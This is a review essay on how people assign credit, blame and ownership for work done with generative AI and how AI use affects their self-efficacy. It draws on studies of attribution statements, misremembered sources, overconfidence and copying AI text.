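Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that using AI lowers the credit for good work more than it lowers the blame for bad work, because people earn the two in different ways. A person has to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for a good outcome, but carelessness is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. For example, an analyst who hands in an AI-written report without reading it has shown no skill if the report is right, but has been negligent if it is wrong.

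In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore to rate, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame a character named Robin deserved for a blog post. Each participant read one version of the story, in which the post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin wrote it by hand from information on the internet, used a standard model such as ChatGPT, or used a personalised model further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. In every version, Robin skimmed the post before publishing it.

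The table shows how many points each kind of AI added or took away compared with writing by hand. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

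In all three countries, Robin received less credit when using a standard model, but not reliably less blame. In the United Kingdom, Robin received more blame, which the theory had not predicted. These results leave out Singapore because a programming error there showed people in the handwriting groups information about language models before they answered. Participants in Singapore still gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one.

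The results support the asymmetry, with some qualifications. Participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one even when no AI was involved, so only the changes in the table can be attributed to AI. Also, a difference that could be due to chance doesn't prove that two groups think alike. Finally, Robin is always careless, and the experiment did not include anyone who checked every claim and still missed a mistake. Such a person might get less blame for using AI, or none.

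Personalisation had a striking effect, since Robin did no more work on the day with the personalised model than with the standard one. Several participants explained that the post would not exist without Robin's earlier writing, so past effort seems to count as well as present effort. Their explanation agrees with Kim and colleagues' later finding about agency, because in both cases people gave more to someone whose own ideas were central to the result. The Chinese results are weaker evidence, because the difference between the two models there could have been due to chance.

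When AI gets the credit but workers remain responsible for its output, they benefit less from using it than its speed suggests. *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, an article in The Next Web, quotes Deepak, an IT developer in India: "The praise goes to AI, but going through its content is our responsibility." Someone in his position gains from AI only if it reduces mistakes or saves enough time to make up for the lost credit.

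### When the penalty shrinks

Evaluators who use AI themselves tend to be more lenient. In Reif and colleagues' hiring study, the people who avoided AI users were non-users, as were the harshest reviewers in Acar and colleagues' experiment. This is only a correlation, because neither study randomly assigned evaluators to use AI. Non-users may disapprove of AI for other reasons, and giving them access to it would not necessarily change their minds.

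Other results suggest that familiarity with AI isn't enough to stop people from judging others harshly for using it. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss of trust was smaller among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but did not disappear. The workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* had all had their own use of AI judged, and still rated others lower for using it. Experience with AI may make people less likely to suspect that its users are lazy, but no less likely to infer that they are less able without it.

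Judgements also depend on the task. eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* reports that Reif and colleagues found people judged AI users less negatively when AI was useful for the job. Claessens, Veitch and Everett found a similar pattern outside hiring, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. People criticised using AI to write code or organise schedules far less than using it for social tasks, where doing the work personally shows care. Some criticism can remain even for technical tasks, since the penalty Acar and colleagues found involved code.

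It is unclear how these penalties will change as AI spreads. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people respond to coworkers' results with AI, argues that once AI is standard, observers learn less from knowing who uses it and pay more attention to what people produce with it. In a team where every analyst uses AI, a manager can hardly penalize one of them for using it. But agents now do more of each job than the chatbots in the early experiments did. Robin's readers gave their ratings in 2023, and more evaluators may now accept AI while also believing, often correctly, that it did most of the work.

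### Contribution statements

If the penalty depends on what people think the worker contributed, telling them what the worker did might reduce it. The Next Web quotes Christoph Riedl, one of Kim's coauthors, as saying that when someone discloses AI use without details, managers seem to assume the person used it in a way that reduced their agency. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports the same assumption among news readers, who take such a label to mean that AI did everything.

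Current ways of recording AI use often leave that assumption in place. Coding assistants such as Claude Code can add a line naming themselves as co-author, but that line doesn't show which code they wrote or how much the programmer shaped it. Deepak began crediting the coding agents he used, and said his managers came to assume the agents had done all his good work. Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, found that engineers there stopped using AI when they had to attribute its contributions. These are individual accounts, and Deepak's managers might explain his stalled promotion differently.

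IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit collects more detail. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* describes it as a voluntary questionnaire with three main questions: how much of the work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit then produces a short or long statement in a standard format. Its designers borrowed from Creative Commons licences, which set out in standard terms how others may use a work, and from CRediT, which many scientific journals use to list what each coauthor did.

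The toolkit grew out of IBM's experience with its own programmers, who were reluctant to tag code written with an assistant, as they were supposed to. Some expected to be embarrassed if colleagues knew. The researchers surveyed 155 IBM workers about different ways of sharing work with AI. Respondents cared how much the AI had contributed and whether it had acted on its own initiative, which a yes or no cannot convey. They also tended to give a person more credit than an AI for an equivalent contribution. People may still be paid less when they use AI, because an analyst may get more credit than an AI would for writing half a report but less than for writing all of it.

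No one knows whether such statements restore credit. IBM Research wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the toolkit will even make people more open about using AI. None of the experiments above gave some evaluators a toolkit statement and others a bare label. The closest evidence is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' later studies, workers recovered most of their pay by doing the core of the task themselves, so a statement that shows they did so might help. But Schilke and Reimann found that rewording a disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust. Managers may also be more likely to believe an experimenter's description of who did what than a worker's own.

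A statement also can't help everyone, since an accurate one should reduce the credit given to an analyst who accepted the AI's text unchanged. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) found a related problem when they asked 727 people about imagined pieces of writing. Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. When AI had taken the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure, but writers saw less. Voluntary disclosure may therefore miss the cases readers most want to know about.

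Even people who are willing to report who contributed what may not know. Riedl and his colleagues use the term "contribution dissolution" for AI reworking a group's ideas until nobody can tell whose they were. *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, in Northeastern Global News, describes a workshop planned for October 2026 at which participants would try to work out who had contributed what to a report, using the finished version, its earlier drafts and a full log of the team's exchanges with AI. If participants disagree even with the whole record, a manager can't expect three answers on a form to be very precise.

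## How people credit themselves for work done with AI

The survey behind IBM's attribution toolkit, reported in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), asked 155 employees to imagine writing something for work with a partner. The partner was an AI system for 77 of them, chosen at random, and a colleague for the other 78. The employees then decided who should get authorship credit for each of 18 ways of sharing the work, such as the partner correcting the spelling or writing half the text.

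The answers ran from −3 to +3, with a lower score meaning that the employee kept more of the credit. At −3 the employee is the sole author, at −2 the partner gets an acknowledgement, at −1 the partner is the secondary author, and at 0 the two are equal authors. The positive scores follow the same steps with the roles reversed, up to +3, where the partner is the sole author.

| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner | Reliable difference? |
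|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Wrote a few sentences | −1.74 | −1.38 | Yes |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turned the employee's notes into a text | −0.04 | +0.17 | No |
| Wrote most of the text | +0.59 | +1.19 | Yes |
| Wrote all of the text | +2.05 | +2.70 | Yes |

In 11 of 17 questions, employees kept reliably more credit with an AI partner than with a colleague who did the same thing. An additional question, in which the partner wrote nothing, only checked that people were paying attention. When the partner wrote half the text, employees gave a colleague close to equal authorship but placed the AI nearer to secondary author. Even when the AI wrote everything, employees on average kept an acknowledgement for themselves.

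The six cases without a reliable difference include checking facts, adding new ideas and making recommendations. The survey had two almost identical questions in which the employee asks the partner for the full text. Their averages differed by about 0.2 points, so gaps of that size, like the one for new ideas, mean little.

Employees seem to have counted the request as part of their own contribution. An AI that wrote a complete text when asked scored 1.85, but one that did so unprompted scored 2.48. Whether a colleague was asked made no reliable difference to the colleague's score. AI that starts work on its own was still rare, so employees were largely guessing about it. If they guessed correctly, an analyst whose agent starts the monthly claims report unprompted will keep less credit than one who asks for it each time.

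The employees' reasons included that people put in effort, that a person has to write the prompts and review the result, and that only a person can be held responsible for it. One employee thought that "the point of attribution is to determine who gets paid" and saw no need to credit a machine.

The scale probably adds to the difference, because it is a single line and any credit an employee withholds from the partner goes to the employee. Someone who thinks a machine can't be an author has to claim the AI's half of the report, even if they would rather say it had no author. The employees may also be unusually inclined to see AI as a tool, since all of them had used generative AI and almost a third built, designed or studied it for a living.

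### Signing what AI wrote

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each publish four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York on a blog-style website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, supplied the others: one they could edit by up to 30 words, one they picked from three options, and one they could not change. Participants filled in the author's name on each postcard themselves.

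Participants also marked who each text should belong to on a line from "me" to "AI". They felt less ownership of each of the three AI postcards than of the one they had written themselves. But for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants named AI as an author, and most signed with their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

People felt more in control when they edited a postcard than when they accepted one unchanged, but they did not reliably feel more ownership. With 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in ownership. Across all the postcards, people who felt 10 points more in control on a 100-point scale felt about 2 points more ownership.

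Someone may sign a postcard without privately claiming the credit. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) separates disclosure (saying whether AI was involved) from attribution (saying what it contributed and how much). An author field mixes the two. Seventeen of the 30 participants thought disclosing AI help should not be compulsory. Some called AI just a tool, which suggests they saw nobody else to credit. Others expected readers to take offence, which suggests they knew the AI had done the work and preferred to hide it.

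A second experiment, with 96 people, compared AI with a fictional human ghostwriter called Sasha. AI had written all the postcards, but participants believed Sasha had written one of the two they received. They were more likely to say a text belonged to Sasha than to the AI. According to He and colleagues, they were also more willing to declare a person's involvement than an AI's. So people give less credit to an AI than to a person when they publish something, as well as when they imagine doing so. However, a postcard has much lower stakes than a report to an employer.

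### When work with AI feels like one's own

People see some of what they make with AI as their own. In August 2026, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that did not (*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, 2026). Sixty-four people described at least one task.

People judged whether work was theirs mostly by who had led the process. They disowned work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. One person described this role as "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". They felt more ownership when they had made the decisions, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its text. Bad output sometimes strengthened that feeling, because rejecting it helped people see what they wanted. They also disowned work they didn't understand, such as code they couldn't fix if it broke.

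People were less sure they could have done the work without AI when they felt the work was theirs. Of the work they felt was theirs, 42% said they definitely could have done it without AI, compared with 63% for work they felt wasn't theirs. For example, two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't draw, and they felt strong ownership of the books that AI illustrated for them.

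How much people cared about a task, rather than whether they could do it alone, may explain whether they felt they owned the result. The tasks they disowned were often chores, such as routine emails, which they could do but didn't care about. They may have used AI for the projects they cared about because they couldn't do those without it. The sample was also small and came largely from the researchers' own networks, so it included many heavy users of AI.

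Even so, the answers show that people can feel ownership of a piece of work and still have low self-efficacy for the skills it required. Someone who made an illustrated book with AI can be proud of the story and the vision while knowing that they can't draw. An analyst may feel that a report is theirs because they chose the question and threw out two weak explanations, yet doubt that they could have done the statistics. A questionnaire that covers only pride or ownership would overstate this analyst's confidence.

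How much ownership people feel may also depend on the software's interface. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 creative writers after each had tried one of three writing systems. The systems did the same things, but one looked like a conversation partner, one like a set of tools and one like magic. The writers based their claims to a text on its style, its ideas or the effort they had spent. Those who used the conversation partner paid more attention to the ideas the AI had contributed. With only about six writers for each version, the study suggests an effect but doesn't measure it. If the effect is real, a company could change how much credit its staff claim by redesigning the interface.

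Guiding the AI doesn't always help people feel that the work is theirs. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read articles, highlight what they thought important and then write an essay with AI suggestions. The AI based its suggestions on the full articles for one group, and only on the passages each person had highlighted for the other. The group whose highlights were used read for longer and highlighted more, but edited less and gave themselves less credit for the essay. Qin and colleagues concluded that highlighting had become a way to give the AI material instead of a way to understand the articles.

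In earlier experiments, writers gave AI more credit than themselves, especially when it had been involved from the start. This is compatible with the IBM survey, because people can take more credit when they work with an AI than when they work with a colleague and still think the AI deserves most of it.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

To divide credit fairly, people have to remember who did what. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 184 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom could do this. Each participant produced 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then a sentence about each one, using a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. In some cases the idea came from the AI and the sentence from the participant, or the other way round.

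About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how often they were right.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
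|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |

Participants could credit each idea only to themselves or to AI, so a wrong answer about an AI idea meant claiming it as their own. They did this 62% of the time when they had put the AI idea into their own words, which is worse than guessing. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting AI with their own idea 36% of the time when AI had written it up.

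On balance, these mistakes favour the person. Suppose an analyst has 40 ideas, ten from each row of the table, and remembers working on all of them. Twenty are the analyst's own. The analyst will claim about eight of the AI's ideas and credit the AI with about four of their own, taking credit for about 24 in total. A different mix of work could reverse this. Someone who always had AI write up their own ideas would only lose credit.

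Participants had little sense of how often they were wrong. They thought they had correctly identified the source of 12% more of the ideas than they had, and 6% more of the sentences. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, they rated their certainty about the idea's source at around 80 out of 100, and were no surer when they were right than when they were wrong.

The study's design may explain part of the effect. Participants saw the sentences again but not the original ideas, so they may have reasoned that an idea was probably theirs if they had written the sentence. They also produced 40 small items in one sitting and didn't know that anyone would ask about them later. An analyst who spends a week on one report will have more to remember it by, and may have the chat history. But people also put AI suggestions into their own words at work, and participants' memory was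 worst when they had done this.

Forgetting can't explain much of the ghostwriter effect, because participants signed their postcards soon after producing them. Forgetting matters more in a yearly performance review, where an analyst may sincerely claim as their own an idea that the AI suggested months earlier.

### Overestimating the result

People can also be wrong about how good the work is. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test to 246 people in the United States. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had solved, how many they would have solved without AI and how many ChatGPT would have solved alone.

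| Who solves the 20 problems | Actual average | Participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Participants without AI | 9.5 (other people, in an earlier study) | 11.6 |

Participants who used AI scored about 3.5 points higher than 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without it in an earlier study. But they also overestimated their own scores by about 3.5 points. Those who knew more about AI were slightly worse at judging how they had done.

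Vanity may not be the main reason participants overestimated their own scores. They overestimated ChatGPT by even more. If they believed it would get nearly 18 problems right, and mostly followed its advice, then 16.5 was a sensible guess for their own score. They also seem to have given the AI too much credit, since they thought it had added about five points to their score, when the comparison with the earlier study suggests three or four.

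Participants' opinion of their unaided ability hardly changed. Before starting, they thought on average that they would solve 11.64 of the problems without AI, and afterwards they thought they would have solved 11.61. This is what Bandura's theory predicts for people who credit a success to outside help. However, nobody told them their scores, and they had expected to solve about 16 with AI, so they had little reason to change their minds.

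The first study had no group of its own working without AI, and people often overestimate themselves even without help. A second study, with 452 people, added such a group and paid participants for accurate estimates, and Fernandes and colleagues report that it found the same pattern.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on these experiments, points out that part of the competence behind AI-assisted work is the system's. A polished report is therefore poor evidence of the analyst's own skill, as in the worked example with Bayes' rule.

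AI doesn't make people overconfident in every setting. In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared participants' predictions with their scores on a six-question final test. All five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.5 to 0.9 questions on average, and the groups with AI did not differ reliably from the group without it. The test's difficulty may matter, since people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones.

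Psychologists had found a similar confusion with internet search, where people seemed to mistake information they had looked up for their own knowledge. In experiments that Matthew Fisher and colleagues published in 2015, people who had looked up explanations online then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics without going online. Adrian Ward reported in 2021 that people who had answered questions with Google's help expected to do better on a later quiz without it.

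Fernandes and colleagues' participants did not make this mistake, possibly because the AI's part was hard to miss. They had to write to ChatGPT about every problem and answer questions that separated their own ability from the AI's. By contrast, people can read a search result in a second and soon feel they already knew it. If this explanation is right, people will be more likely to confuse AI's ability with their own when it completes sentences and formulas as they type in a document or spreadsheet than when they have to open a separate chat window.

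### Why authors and observers disagree

Authors keep more credit when their partner is an AI than when it is a person. Observers seem to do the reverse. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, they paid designers less when they worked with AI, but not when they worked with another designer. The two groups were answering different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that authors flatter themselves or that observers are unfair.

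The IBM employees divided the credit for a text between two partners, while the people paying designers decided how much a piece of work was worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a report written without AI is worth 100 points of credit. An analyst who shares the writing equally with a colleague gets 50. If AI writes half of it instead, the analyst and observers all agree that the report took less effort and deserves only 70 points, and that the AI should get just 30% of them. The analyst keeps the other 70%, or 49 points. That is a larger share than the analyst got when working with a colleague, but slightly less credit, and about half the credit for writing the report alone.

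Authors also know, at least for a while, which parts they wrote and what they rejected, while observers often know only that AI was involved and may assume that it did most of the work. The IBM employees also all had experience with generative AI, while the observers were mostly members of the public recruited online. Evaluators who use AI themselves tend to be more lenient.

When an AI writes a text, observers may sometimes give more weight to a person's past writing than the person does. In the experiment with the character Robin, British and American observers gave almost as much credit for a post written by a model trained on Robin's own writing as for one written by hand. The people who published the postcards believed that GPT-3 had learned from their writing, but they still felt that the texts belonged more to the AI. This comparison is also imperfect because credit and ownership differ.

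A direct comparison would need authors and observers from the same population to judge the same work on the same scales. Researchers could randomly assign analysts to write a report alone, with a colleague or with AI, and record every step. The analysts would then say what share of the credit they deserved, how much credit the report deserved in total and what bonus would be fair. One group of observers would answer the same questions after seeing the report and a note on who or what had helped. A second group would also see the full record.

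The second group of observers would show how much of the disagreement comes from missing information. Suppose authors who worked with AI give themselves 70 points out of 100, observers with the full record give them 60, and observers with only the label give them 40. Then 20 of the 30 points between the authors and the label-only observers come from what those observers don't know, and a better contribution statement might close that part of the gap. The other 10 come from the authors' point of view. To test whether that is self-serving bias, researchers could tell a random half of the authors that their report had failed and see whether they then attribute more of the work to the AI.

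## Experiments on confidence to work without AI

People who claim most of the credit for a report they made with AI may still doubt that they could write the next one alone. To test whether working with AI changes people's confidence, researchers have them work with and without it and ask how confident they feel. Some researchers asked about working alone, some about the piece of work people had just done with AI, and some about creativity in general. Confidence fell in some experiments, rose in others and stayed the same in the rest, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because the questions were different.

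### Copying AI text

Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak ran the experiment that most directly addresses confidence to work without AI, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. They gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management two writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, they told one group to write without AI, another to use AI to develop their own ideas, and a third to copy and paste what the AI produced. Everyone then did the second task without AI. After each task, participants answered questions about their self-efficacy, which the researchers defined as confidence to do a task without AI.

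Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that after the first task, people who had copied had nearly 10% lower self-efficacy than people who had written alone, found the work nearly 10% less meaningful, and felt nearly 20% less ownership of it. People who had collaborated with the AI did not differ meaningfully from those who had written alone. After the second task, the people who had copied still had lower self-efficacy and found the work less meaningful, although by then they had written a text themselves.

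A second experiment supports the results for ownership and meaning. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared 408 people who completed a task either with AI or by hand. Those who used AI felt less ownership of the work and found less meaning in it, but these differences were smaller among people who were very satisfied with their jobs.

The 10% is a gap between groups, so copying may not have made anyone less confident than they were at the start. Writing alone may have raised confidence, and the people who copied may have missed that gain. In the worked example with Bayes' rule, one success leaves an analyst who worked alone with a belief of 0.80 and one who used AI with 0.51. If both then write a good report alone, the figures rise to 0.94 and 0.81. The gap shrinks by more than half but does not close, because the analyst who used AI has one unaided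 success instead of two.

We should therefore expect a lasting gap even if the only harm from copying was a lost chance to practise. Penn State's account describes the decline as an erosion that people can't easily undo by returning to work without AI. That may be true, but writing one short text is very little practice. Bandura's clients needed repeated independent successes before their new confidence was secure.

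The satisfaction ratings suggest that copying did have a further effect. After the first task, people who had copied from the AI reported up to 29% more enjoyment and satisfaction with the result than people who had written alone. After the second, they were 21% less satisfied than people who had written alone both times. Everyone did the same kind of second task under the same conditions, so the difference must come from what they had done before. Collaborating with the AI on the first task protected people against this drop.

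People who had just handed in polished prose with almost no effort probably judged their own writing by that standard. If so, the second text may not have felt like a success, and would then have done little to restore their confidence. Yin's similar explanation is that people are reluctant to write without AI again after so easy a first task, and feel unneeded once they have seen AI do the job well.

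The researchers told people how to use AI, which makes the comparison fair, but in most offices people choose for themselves. An analyst may paste in AI text for a routine summary they could easily write, and lose no confidence, or may do so because they already doubt themselves. The session also lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show what happens to someone who copies AI text for a year.

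The experiment could have missed a small increase or decrease in confidence from collaboration. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 90 people, which gives a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations for the difference between two groups. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average.

### Confidence from one prompt to the next

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence repeatedly during a single writing task, which can show when it changes, unlike one rating at the end. In the study, 302 people had half an hour to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with the language model GPT-4.1 in a chat panel beside the text. Before each new prompt, they had to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the essay on their own, and how much they trusted the model to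 help. They sent just under five prompts on average.

Confidence fell by 0.115 points with each turn, or a little more than half a point over five turns, while trust rose by 0.111 points a turn. People who trusted the model more lost confidence more slowly. But average trust was already 6 out of 7, and the estimates imply that even someone with complete trust would have lost about 0.08 points a turn.

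Most people changed less than this average, and some changed far more. About 57% stayed within about a point of where they began. Another 28% ended at least two points lower, 11% fell by that much and then recovered, and 4% ended at least two points higher.

People whose confidence ended lower made more requests for direct edits than those whose confidence stayed stable, and often followed one such request with another. Those whose confidence recovered asked for feedback more often than those who ended lower. People who ended lower also used more of the model's wording and ideas, and felt less like they had written their essays themselves.

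Park and colleagues suggest that writers who ask AI for feedback still decide what to change, while those who ask for edits leave those decisions to the model. For example, an analyst who asks "Is my explanation for the rise in claims convincing?" still has to fix the explanation. If the analyst instead asks the AI to improve the paragraph, they get a better paragraph but may conclude that they could not have written it.

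Loss of confidence may also have come first, leading people to ask for edits to get the essay over with. All three main groups began with almost the same confidence, about 6 out of 7, so the difference didn't come from their starting levels. But the experiment did not assign anyone to ask for edits or feedback, so it can't show whether the requests or the loss of confidence came first.

The experiment also had no group that wrote without AI, so some of the fall may have come from an essay that turned out to be harder than people expected. The question changed slightly too, from academic writing in general in the opening rating to this essay in the later ones. The scale left more room for falls than for rises. Someone who starts at 6 out of 7 can't gain two points, so the experiment was bound to find fewer large gains than large losses.

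### Confidence in work done with AI

Park and colleagues let writers choose what to ask for, while Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) decided which part of the work ChatGPT would do. In their pilot study, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Korean undergraduates each wrote two argumentative essays with help on ideas, on sentences, on both or on neither, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each essay.

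| Help from ChatGPT | Students | Average confidence | Change from first essay to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and sentences | 4 | 82.2 | +0.5 |
| Ideas only | 2 | 80.1 | +11.1 |
| Sentences only | 5 | 76.6 | −5.7 |
| None | 2 | 61.8 | +1.3 |

The study had only 13 students, so these figures are little more than anecdotal evidence. None of the differences between the groups was statistically reliable. One student in the group that had no help was used to writing with AI and struggled without it, which accounts for much of that group's low average.

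In Song and colleagues' study, all five students who had help only with sentences became less confident. Most of them gave ChatGPT a complete draft to revise, much like the writers in Park and colleagues' experiment who asked for edits. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, all five would fall by chance about once in 32 times. The pattern is worth testing again, but the study had four groups, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a pattern by chance.

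Students rated statements about the essay they had just written, such as "I was able to use evidence effectively to support my claims". A student whose evidence came from ChatGPT can agree with that statement and still not know how to find evidence alone. Song and colleagues suggest that full help may build confidence in writing with AI rather than in writing independently. So the high scores of students who had the most help don't contradict the lower self-efficacy of the professionals who copied.

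The same distinction explains an older result that people often cite as evidence that AI builds confidence. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 professionals two writing tasks and let half use ChatGPT for the second. Those with access finished about 10 minutes sooner, received better grades from evaluators, and enjoyed the task about 0.40 standard deviations more.

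Noy and Zhang reported that ChatGPT also raised self-efficacy, by 0.20 standard deviations, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). They asked people how skilled or effective they had felt during the task, which most of the treated group did with ChatGPT. Of those given access, 68% said they had submitted its first output unedited, much like the professionals whom Lee, Yin and their colleagues told to copy. They also enjoyed the task. Noy and Zhang did not ask them about writing the next text alone.

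The timing may have helped too. Only about 30% of Noy and Zhang's participants had used ChatGPT before, and many wrote that they enjoyed discovering it. Producing a press release in minutes was a novelty in early 2023. An analyst who gets a whole report from an agent in late 2026 may take that for granted and feel no more skilled.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a clearer increase. They asked people to plan events such as a dinner party or a staff retreat. In one experiment with 300 participants, they randomly assigned some to see advice from a generative AI system. Seeing the advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. But the question was again about the task they had just done: "How confident were you in planning this event?"

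In their other experiment, 200 people chose whether to ask an AI for advice. Those who asked became more confident in the AI, and those who declined became more confident in themselves. This fits the idea that people learn about whoever did the work, but the people who asked for advice also had less confidence in themselves to begin with.

Colombatto and colleagues also removed an important step from each piece of AI advice to see whether participants would notice. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Their confidence rose with the length of their plans, despite the gaps.

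### Confidence in one's creativity

A third set of experiments measured creative self-efficacy, the belief that one can come up with new ideas. Questions about it usually don't mention AI or any particular task. *AI integration and workforce development* (Francis Xavier, Korunka and Reiter-Palmon, 2025) used statements such as "I feel confident in my ability to propose novel ideas". Its 480 participants, who worked in business roles in the United Kingdom and Mexico, decided which of four products should get a bigger marketing budget, once with sales data alone and once with ChatGPT's analysis as well.

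Average creative self-efficacy was 4.07 before the AI-assisted task and 4.08 after it. This is not very surprising, because choosing between four products takes little creativity, and people are unlikely to revise a long-held opinion of their own imagination after one short exercise.

The paper's abstract says that men's creative self-efficacy fell, but its table shows a rise from 4.12 to 4.18, which could easily be due to chance. Women's scores fell from 4.01 to 3.98, which could also be due to chance. Francis Xavier's doctoral thesis repeats the claim about men, but the published figures do not support it.

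The thesis *The Human Factor in AI Integration* (Francis Xavier, 2025) also describes a follow-up in which people used AI over several sessions. Creative self-efficacy grew steadily among collectivistic participants, who tend to put the group's goals ahead of their own. If that result holds up, single-session experiments may miss slow gains for some people as well as slow losses for others.

*Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* reports a randomised trial in which 112 students wrote stories in two stages, working before the AI, after it, alongside it or without it. None of these arrangements raised creative self-efficacy. When students took turns with the AI, in either order, their stories were also less creative than those written without AI. The trial found no evidence that going first protects a writer's confidence or creativity, though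 with about 28 students in each group it could have missed a modest change in confidence.

In another experiment, reported in *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, people who created something with AI became less confident that they could use creativity to solve problems, with the average score falling from 4.10 to 3.67. They also felt less able to think of new ideas. The control group's confidence did not change reliably.

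How people work with the AI may explain some of these differences. *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students* describes an earlier experiment in which people who wrote poems with AI had higher creative self-efficacy than people who only edited AI poems (4.62 compared with 3.74). The gap between collaborating and copying among the professionals was in the same direction. But experts also judged the co-written poems to be more creative, so these writers may have felt more creative partly because they had written better poems.

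### Overrating the result while doubting oneself

In some experiments people overestimate their AI-assisted work, and in others they lose confidence in themselves. Both findings can hold because the quality people expect from a report written with AI depends on what they think they could do alone and how much they think the AI adds. If their estimate of the AI's contribution rises by more than their estimate of their own ability falls, they may expect a better report even as they lose confidence in themselves.

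| The analyst's estimate, out of 100 | Before using AI | After using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of a report written alone | 60 | 55 |
| Improvement from AI | 15 | 30 |
| Quality of a report written with AI | 75 | 85 |

If the finished report deserves 70, the analyst now overrates it by 15 points and feels 5 points less able to write one alone. Park and colleagues found that trust in the model rose as confidence fell. Fernandes and colleagues' participants overestimated their scores with ChatGPT, but their opinion of their unaided ability did not change.

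Reading fluent AI text can lead an analyst to overrate the AI and underrate their own writing. The text looks more reliable than it is, so the analyst thinks better of both the AI and the report, and their own drafts then look clumsy by comparison. The professionals who copied AI text were more satisfied with it than others were with their own writing, and were then less satisfied with what they wrote themselves. The first impression goes uncorrected if nobody finds the AI's mistakes, as with the steps missing from the event plans.

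Lower confidence can be warranted, though. Fernandes and colleagues' participants seem to have overrated their unaided ability too. If an analyst starts out equally overconfident, seeing a better report may make their view of their own ability more accurate. Researchers need to compare confidence with a score for unaided work to tell whether it has fallen too far.

This combination can cause problems for an employer. An analyst in this position may send out an AI-assisted report without checking it, then avoid a job that has to be done without AI. An employer who asked only "How confident are you in this report?" would not discover either problem.

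### Does success with AI count as mastery?

Copying a good text from AI does not seem to work as a mastery experience. The professionals who did it were pleased with the result but less confident about working alone than those who wrote their own text. Bandura predicted this for success that people credit to outside help. Walsh's students, who got hints but still had to do nearly all the work themselves, showed no such loss of confidence.

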